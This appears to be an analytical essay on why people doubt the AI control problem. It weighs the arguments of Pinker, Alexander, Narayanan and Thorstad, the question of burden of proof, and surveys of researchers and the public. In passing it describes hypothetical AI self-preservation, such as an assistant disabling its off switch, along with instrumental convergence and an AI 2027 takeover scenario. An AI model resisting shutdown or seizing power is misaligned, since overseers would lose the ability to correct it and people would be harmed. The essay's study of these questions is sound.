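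The fact that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is also less reassuring than it sounds. Developers did not know how to write a program that could do original mathematics, but they trained large models and found that the models could do it. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Newport could correctly reply that proving theorems is still a long way from outperforming people at nearly everything, but sceptics have recently been poor at judging how far off such advances are.

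Narayanan has a more careful reason for doubt. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI could write almost all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They ship products somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and their software is not clearly better for its users. He expects the same in research, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people doing the hard-to-specify work between those tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control.

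Narayanan (2026) also says what would change his mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, he said that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as self-improvement. If AI systems built their successors in a closed loop without people, human control could fail, and he wants regulators to concentrate on that. A reasonable sceptic ought to be able to name such a condition. But some companies are trying to bring this one about, so the evidence that would persuade him might arrive at the same time as the danger.

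The philosopher David Thorstad questions not only whether AI systems would seek power but also whether they could improve themselves very fast. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up research. If a project takes eight months of coding and two months of experiments, making the coding ten times faster cuts the total from ten months to 2.8, but no speedup in coding alone can cut it below two.

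This is a good argument against an explosion but a weaker one for calm, because a project that takes two months instead of ten is going five times as fast, and at that rate a decade of research would take two years. The philosopher Williams (2026) makes the same point about scepticism in general in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments show only that people who expect superintelligence soon are wrong about its speed and scale. He thinks the worried side has the better record of forecasting capabilities. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July 2025.

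### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that debates reward quick put-downs over truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he accepts that AI has real dangers but stands by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

Pinker first argues that people worried about superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can get the knowledge it needs about the world only by observation and experiment.

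Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to go together in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

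Alexander also reviews Pinker's record. In 2022, both joined an argument about why GPT-3 could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander expected larger models to manage it and Pinker did not. GPT-4 did it easily, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Anyone who dismissed the control problem because AI could not reason can no longer rely on that premise. If a sceptic always places the limit of AI just beyond what the newest model can do, that model's shortcomings were probably never the real reason for the doubt.

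Pinker's point about observation is stronger. The most famous results of 2026 came in mathematics and software, where a computer can check an answer without observing the outside world. A machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would still need experiments to learn how an untested drug behaves in the human body, which take time and usually involve people who could object. But this need would only slow down a system that can read every published experiment and hire a laboratory.

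Pinker's argument is weaker on motives. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quotes his complaint that worried people imagine an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and objects that Pinker seems not to know about instrumental convergence. The objection is fair, since the assistant that disables its off switch to finish the invoices has no desire to dominate. Thorstad makes a better sceptical argument, that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it as far as human extinction. Alexander's evidence about rising capabilities does not answer this argument, which is about what machines would try to do.

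In November, Pinker discussed *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In the forecast's worst ending, an AI system cures most diseases, covers the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Three years earlier, Pinker had complained that people who tell such stories build long chains of abstract reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023).

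How much this matters depends on how dubious the assumptions are. If a catastrophe requires five things to be true and each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is about 0.2%. If each has a 70% chance, the overall chance is 17%, not far below the range Alexander has given for human extinction from AI, between one in five and one in three. A person can therefore doubt every step and still arrive at a frightening number. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). The piece is a satire, but Robbins seriously observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned.

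### Who has to prove what

If nobody can calculate the risk, a lot depends on who has to prove their case. Sceptics usually want strong evidence of danger before anyone raises the alarm, while worried people want strong evidence of safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. Williams bases the sceptics' demand on the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, since few claims are more extraordinary than the end of humanity within a few years.

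A made-up example shows how each rule leads to its conclusion. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A ten-year pause in AI development would remove that risk completely, but 10 million people would die because new medicines would arrive later.

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Expected deaths from going ahead | Deaths from pausing | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10 million | Pausing |
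| 1 in 800 | 10 million | 10 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10 million | Going ahead |

Someone who wants evidence of danger first will treat the chance as close to zero until shown otherwise and go ahead, while someone who wants evidence of safety first will start near the top of the table and pause. If there is little evidence either way, neither has a reason to change their estimate, so the decision depends on which kind of evidence they required first.

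Asking for evidence of danger works well when mistakes are small and people can learn from them, but it fails if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe itself. It also demands too much proof when the possible harm from continuing is far greater than the harm from pausing. In the example, a 1% risk would be quite hard to demonstrate, yet it is eight times the level at which pausing becomes the better choice.

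Asking for evidence of safety fails because nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, describes how physicists at Los Alamos did check for one possible disaster before the first atomic bomb test, which was that the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They found an acceptable margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. No one can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence. A worried person will conclude that nobody should build it, while a sceptic will say that nobody has described the danger precisely enough to calculate the risk.

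The demand for proof of safety becomes absurd if the possible loss is large enough. If extinction also prevented 10 quadrillion future lives, the pause in the example would be worthwhile at a risk of one in a billion. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. They were responding to the 2023 statement on extinction, and think the risk is too small to be a global priority. The comparison is fair for a risk of one in a billion, but less so for the 10% that Geoffrey Hinton once suggested, because people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

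Richards and colleagues add that researchers who really believed in the danger would want to stop all AI research, and that most of them do not. But people often fail to act on what they believe, so this is weak evidence of what researchers think.

*High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that protecting humanity from extinction now is worth a huge amount only if the danger later falls, since otherwise some other disaster will probably soon destroy what people saved. In its simple model, every century that humanity survives has the same value and every century brings the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20%, humanity can expect a future worth four centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If the risk is only 1%, the expected future is worth 99 centuries, and halving this century's risk raises it to 99.5, the same gain of half a century.

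Those who fear superintelligence usually think the danger will fall, because a safe superintelligence could protect people from other threats. Given Thorstad's result, they need to defend that belief. The result does not affect the table above, which covers only people alive today.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the table because they think nobody can fill in its first column. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Nobody has past cases or a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. MIRI reports that Hinton has given both 10% and more than 50%. But if the probability is unknown, nobody can say that it is below one in 800 either, so the uncertainty is no better a reason for going ahead than for stopping.

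They respond by choosing policies that help whichever side is right, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They are especially wary of restrictions, because they think a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious point, and many opponents of AI regulation seem to hold it sincerely. The same principle can also count against building a superintelligence, since a company that does so puts everyone at risk based on a belief in its safety that reasonable people can reject.

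A pause might also fail. If one country stopped alone and this reduced the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, the pause would save an expected 8 million lives in the example but lose 10 million. Someone can therefore fully believe in the danger and still reasonably oppose a particular remedy.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics think talking about the risk does damage now, whether or not the risk is small. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics have limited time, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If preventing extinction becomes a global priority, they expect surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers to get less attention.

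The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

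This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed supply of worry. But a survey participant can be very concerned about everything on the list, while a legislator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant to give has to leave something out. The experiments did not test how legislators or foundations would choose. They also could not show what happens after months of coverage, or which stories an editor drops to make room for one about extinction. When Coleman and colleagues made people choose between issues, extinction looked much less urgent than when people were asked about it alone.

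Some of the conflict is about rules rather than attention, so more attention from everyone would not remove it. Restricting the release of open models, which anyone can download and change, makes sense if the aim is to stop a dangerous system from spreading, but Richards and colleagues worry that it would also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that compromise is difficult here, because a policy that spreads power widely protects well against powerful companies but poorly against a superintelligence.

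In other cases the two sides want much the same thing. Newport does not believe in superintelligence, but he wants governments to intervene because he thinks the companies' pursuit of it makes them reckless. He and someone who fears extinction could support the same rule against releasing poorly contained agents. In that case, attention to either danger would also help reduce the other.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

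The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false by where it came from. A man may check the stove because he is anxious and still be right that he left it on. Likewise, even if psychologists proved that Newport doubts superintelligence only because the thought of it upsets him, that would not show whether anyone can build one.

The origin of a belief matters when people have to take someone's word for it. If an engineer with shares in an AI company would be 95% likely to call its models safe whether they were safe or dangerous, her assurance is no evidence either way, and a listener should keep the view he held before she spoke. If she also gives an argument, he can check it himself, and her shares have no bearing on whether it is sound.

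Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI and have to rely on experts. Evidence that the experts are biased gives them a reason to discount the experts' testimony, but not a reason to believe the opposite. The experiments on scope neglect, conformity and motivated reasoning can therefore show that a sceptic's confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, but not that the danger is real.

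The same limit applies to psychological explanations of why people believe in doom. Those who attribute the belief to male status anxiety, for example, assume that clever men fear losing their place to something cleverer, but a man with that fear might notice a real threat to his status sooner than other men would. Alexander accused Pinker of repeating similar claims, including that worried people cannot be trusted because they have unconventional lifestyles. Pinker denied that this had been his main contribution.

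Others attribute the worry about superintelligence to science fiction. Cegłowski, who called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people", noted that computers taking over the world are a staple of the genre. More usefully, he then laid out the premises that Nick Bostrom's argument needs, so that his audience could examine them. Films may well explain why the idea comes to mind so easily, but that doesn't make it false, since films also featured video calls and talking machines long before anyone built them.

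The most common comparison is with religion. Newport says the companies are trying to summon "an AI messiah", and O'Sullivan calls their leaders "prophets". The similarities include a small group of believers and a coming event that will bring either paradise or destruction. Past failed prophecies justify some initial doubt, but once someone has a specific argument to examine, the resemblance gives no further reason to doubt it. The fear that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere also sounded like an apocalyptic prophecy, and the physicists at Los Alamos addressed it by calculating whether it could happen.

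Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a more recent comparison, likening fear of AI extinction to the panic over Covid. People did panic, and some of what they did was foolish, but the virus also killed millions of people.

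## How widespread the reluctance is among researchers and the public

In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In March 2026, a team at University College London reported that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk. The two figures, both from surveys of thousands of people, are compatible because the first is a probability and the second is a share of researchers. Neither shows how many researchers dismiss the control problem. Most Americans say AI might destroy humanity when a pollster raises the subject, but their answers don't show how much they think about it otherwise.

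### A probability and a worst worry

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its latest published results are from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each person gave a probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

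Each respondent answered one of three versions of this question, assigned at random. The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 10% for the one about people being unable to control advanced AI, and 5% for the one about the next 100 years. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Respondents still gave it a higher number, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to believe. The 5% is therefore only a rough indication of what researchers think.

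Researchers' estimates also varied widely around the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the general version, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Grace and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The UCL team did not ask for probabilities. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They then sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came well down the list, but several other categories cover related worries:

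| Category | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Relying on AI for important decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |
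| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases" |

*Categories in the UCL survey that come closest to the control problem.*

The shares for these categories add up to 12%, but one answer could go into as many as three categories. The share of researchers with a worry of this kind could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if every such answer was counted three times, to 12%, if none was counted more than once. Even the 12% maximum may be too high, since the example for "advanced AI" hardly sounds like a worry, and some answers about alignment may concern the systems people use today.

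How O'Donovan and colleagues grouped the answers also affects which worries look rare. They combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use into one category of concern about how people use AI, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned at least one of these. They reported existential risk separately, at 3%.

### Why a top worry does not measure disbelief

A researcher can take extinction seriously and still name another problem as the greatest worry, because that problem seems more likely or is already happening. Similarly, a car owner may say that repair bills worry them most, yet still wear a seat belt because they know crashes can kill.

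Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and an 80% chance of filling elections with fake news. If they all worry most about what is most likely, the UCL question will show nobody worried about extinction, while the AI Impacts question will give a median of 5%. Suppose instead that three researchers think extinction is very likely and the other 97 think it is impossible. The UCL question will then show 3% worried about extinction, and the AI Impacts question will give a median of zero.

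The UCL result alone is consistent with almost everyone in the field thinking either that the danger is imaginary or that it is real but not the most pressing problem. The AI Impacts result is evidence against the first possibility, provided that its respondents are representative of the field.

Some of the UCL answers express disbelief. One researcher, worried about how people use AI, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another complained that people see AI as an evil, as if they lived in a science fiction film. But the team counted worries, so nobody knows how many other researchers would have agreed. Only 1.4% said nothing about AI worried them.

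The AI Impacts question has the opposite weakness, because a probability estimate does not show how much the respondent cares about the risk. Grace and colleagues did find broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. That is some evidence against complete indifference, but a researcher can say that somebody should do more without doing anything about it.

### The dispute over method

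Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the 2023 survey, also objected to questions that told people to assume someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Not all researchers expect this, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. But the three versions of the extinction question don't make this assumption, and they produced similar answers.

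He also doubts that most participants analysed the risk carefully, and this complaint is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part, told Scientific American that he later regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Other critics noted that AI Impacts gets some of its money from funders linked to effective altruism, who have supported campaigns on existential risk.

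Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she accepts that the answers are unreliable as forecasts. But she thinks even rough guesses are enough to disprove the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

Grace also argues that a higher response rate among worried researchers does not explain the result. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paid those who took part, typically $50. About 15% took part. Among those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%.

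Refusals like Dietterich's could make the field look more worried than it is. A tiny informal poll suggested that about a tenth of non-participants might have stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks the true figure is lower. A tenth of non-participants would be about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-participants resemble the people who answered, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which is still 5%. Principled refusals would have to be far more common to change the result.

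People who write 5% may also not mean it. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, who gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, nobody else has observed this effect, and that a researcher who meant a tiny number would have entered 0% or 1%. But if AI researchers respond in the same way, many of those who gave 5% are closer to disbelief than their answers suggest.

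O’Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all. They think it treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace answers that the UCL team's own sample is weaker. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, offered no payment and reported a response rate of 7.6%. But that rate counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis are about 4% of those invited, and O’Donovan and colleagues accept that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

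AI Impacts has the better sample, though the UCL team's question is better for finding out what researchers think about unprompted. Both surveys are old. The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024, when AI systems could not yet do original mathematics or write most of a company's code, and its paper appeared almost two years later.

Opinion seems to have shifted since 2023, when Grace and colleagues found researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The change may not be entirely about control, since someone can also want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections.

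Surveys of people who already work on AI risk or attend events about it are a poor guide to opinion in the field. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference from the AI Impacts survey to the audience having chosen to attend. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on AI risk, a group unlikely to be complacent about it. They rated AI a severe threat to national security and to the financial and information technology sectors.

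### Company researchers and academics

The surveys do not show that researchers at companies worry less about extinction than academics do, although they should if a stake in AI makes people doubt its dangers. Karanam, who sorted most of the UCL answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of respondents named existential risk in industry and academia. AI Impacts also found a median of at least 5% in both groups.

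The UCL comparison is rather imprecise, because 77% of the sample worked at universities or research organisations. If the rest named existential risk at the average rate, only about 30 of them did, so the team could easily have missed a moderate difference. Most of the companies were also probably not building the most advanced models, so their staff had less to lose from a halt than engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

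One finding does fit the self-interest explanation. Company researchers were more likely than the others to think the public is too worried about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%), and hardly any named the environment. These views may reflect a financial interest in AI, but people who work with a technology every day might also reasonably think that outsiders exaggerate its dangers.

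Researchers' main worries differed according to whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The UCL team asked about this without defining AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. About half agreed that AGI is inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

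This fits the view that the reluctance is reasonable, at least in the sense that how much people worry follows from their other beliefs. A researcher who thinks nobody will build AGI has little reason to worry about controlling it. In a smaller survey that O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, 76% of 475 members of AAAI, the field's main scientific society, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may accept that a superintelligence would be hard to control but still see no urgency. If so, AI progress in 2026 should have changed more minds than any further argument about whether a superintelligence could be switched off.

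People who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the great majority of them still named some other worry.

### What the public says when asked

Members of the public are more negative about AI than AI researchers are. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, could not think of any positive effect AI has on people's lives. The two groups mostly agreed about the harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest.

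O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who compared the results with a separate survey of the public. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, roughly twice the share among the public. Another 21% were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public. In a Pew Research Center survey, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation.

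These surveys were about AI in general. When pollsters ask Americans about human survival, most express concern. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control.

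Public First polled 2,064 American adults for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, and 26% called it moderate. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In a Quinnipiac University poll the same month, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

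Coxon's post may have raised these numbers, but it can't explain the YouGov poll, which came almost a year earlier. Common Dreams reports another poll, published a day after he resigned, in which 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Most respondents had probably answered before they could have heard of him.

Survey results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Public First offered a choice between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose to pause while 31% chose to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one, so at least the overall negative lean does not depend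 on a single pollster's phrasing.

The probability people have in mind is less clear. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 5% within about a century, which is hard to reconcile with a majority calling extinction from AI alone "likely". The shorter time limit and the answer format may explain part of the difference. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% could honestly call it a moderate risk, and people who tick "almost certain" may be expressing dislike of AI companies more than making a forecast.

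### Concern without priority

An issue's salience is how high it ranks among the problems people call important. Salience can be low even when many people tell pollsters they are concerned, because a question about AI brings the issue to mind and it takes no effort to agree that it is another worry.

To measure salience, pollsters have to make people choose between issues or ask an open question before mentioning AI. Coleman and colleagues had people choose, and extinction came sixth of eight issues. Trippenbach and colleagues reported few Google searches for "AI regulation" before August 2025, which also suggests that AI had low salience.

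Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is becoming more salient to voters, but does not measure this well. In June 2026, the *AI Safety Majority Report* from the advocacy group AIPI found that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Voters could expect this without caring about AI themselves.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Control therefore ranks near the top of the public's goals for AI policy. But people were almost as likely to want the government to protect workers, and the pollsters did not ask them to weigh AI against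 healthcare or inflation.

People may see AI as a pressing issue for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose greatest concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job. They also report that data centres had become prominent in major election campaigns. A candidate could win votes on either issue without mentioning the control problem.

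### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

The best evidence on the public's reasons comes from 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on extinction. In a first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new group of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorizes the explanations of the 342 who disagreed.

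| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown." |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon." |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% | "It will only do as programed." |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced." |
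| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness." |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

*Reasons Americans gave in 2023 for disagreeing with the CAIS statement. One person could give several.*

Low priority was the most common reason, and younger people gave it much more often than older people (43% against 28%), many of them mentioning climate change. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which makes this objection easy to raise, since someone could think AI is very dangerous and still disagree that it ranks with those risks. Others ranked AI lower because they doubted the danger. One person called pandemics and wars over resources "much more realistic threats", which expresses both a priority and some disbelief.

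Clear disbelief was less common. At most 40% of those who disagreed, or about one in eight of everyone questioned, said that AI won't cause extinction, will stay under control, isn't capable of it or belongs in science fiction. The share is lower if some people gave more than one of these answers. Some of their reasons are decades old. In 1960, Norbert Wiener was already arguing against the view that a machine does only what people programmed it to do.

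The people who said "not yet" would be the most interesting to survey again, because their reasons depended on the state of the technology in 2023. One complained that Siri could not even take down text messages properly. Another thought AI might be a concern in a few years, but that for now it was "just taking information and rewriting it". Those reasons have since become much weaker, so a second survey would show how much they had mattered to the people who gave them. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold an opinion and may make up an explanation afterwards. The sample was also an unweighted group of online volunteers, so the percentages are approximate.

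### Which form is common in which group

The most common form of reluctance among the American public seems to be giving the risk low priority. Most people accept that AI could threaten humanity, but in the one study that had them rank extinction against ordinary problems, they put it near the bottom. Only a minority doubt the risk, though probably a larger minority than the 2023 explanations suggest. In the Public First poll, more than a third of adults did not rate the risk as even moderate.

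Researchers' views are harder to classify. Half of those in the AI Impacts survey gave a probability of at least 5%, so outright disbelief was probably not the majority view in 2023, unless the respondents were very unusual or did not mean what they wrote. Researchers' top worries in 2024 were mostly about other things, as one would expect if many of them also gave the problem low priority. But the 5% figure and the answers naming misinformation came from different samples, so nobody has shown that the typical researcher both gives a probability that high and worries more about other things.

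Opinion surveys provide very little evidence about whether people who believe AI is dangerous fail to act on that belief. SmarterArticles notes that 85% of chatbot users in the YouGov poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and suggests that people set aside the thought of extinction and keep using them. But these users are not necessarily the people who think AI will destroy humanity. Even if they were, people can find a chatbot helpful and still fear its successors, and one person who stops using it barely changes the risk. Using a chatbot is therefore weak evidence of inaction. The conduct of researchers who build AI would be better evidence, but the surveys did not cover what these researchers had done about their beliefs.

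A better survey would ask the same people all the questions. It would first ask them to name the most important problems in the world, before mentioning AI. They would then estimate the chance that people lose control of AI with catastrophic results by a fixed date, half answering in percentages and half in the form "1 in X". After that, they would rank the problem against others and list anything they had done about it in the past year, such as changing jobs, turning down a project, giving money or writing to a representative. Someone who answers "one in ten million" doesn't believe in the risk. Someone who answers 5% and ranks the problem twentieth gives it a low priority, and someone who answers 20%, ranks it first and has done nothing believes in the risk but hasn't acted on it.

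For researchers, the survey would also need to record where they work and whether they own shares in an AI company, and to question the same people again after they change jobs. Grace suggests paying some of the people who ignore such surveys much more than $50 to take part, to find out whether they think differently. This might persuade researchers who were merely busy, though Dietterich might still refuse.

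## Whether hearing the arguments changes minds

If people set the control problem aside because they have never heard a good case for it, hearing one should make them take it more seriously. If they have a motive for doubting it, or have already weighed the arguments and found them weak, hearing the arguments again should change little. Researchers have tested this with interventions ranging from a single paragraph to eight weeks of debate. The results are evidence about why people are reluctant, but not about whether the arguments are right, since a good speaker can also persuade an audience of something false.

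### What AI experts have heard of

Krueger thought his colleagues dismissed arguments they did not know. To find out how much experts know, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. The 111 who took part rated how well they knew ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. Those who held the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlap a good deal. Overall,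 77% of participants agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found a similar division by other means, interviewing 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. One of the main debates they identified is whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a humanlike mind. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will reject the first step of an argument about what an agent would do to protect its goals, however well she understands the rest.

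In Field's survey, 21% of experts said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. People often misreport the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, and even the survey's abstract does so. Experts were also unfamiliar with parts of their own field, as 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning. They can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence.

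The experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity explains only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Even that may come mostly from a few AI safety researchers, whom Field recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey. Their published averages are consistent with a group of just seven. They rated the claim that the risks are overstated at 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. If all seven knew the term well, and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's view, the whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.2.

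The direction of causation is also uncertain. Reading about AI safety may make researchers worry, but worried researchers have more reason to read about it, and those who find the first article silly are unlikely to read another. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish this. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and those already interested in AI safety were probably more likely to accept. If so, researchers in general may know even less about these ideas than the participants did.

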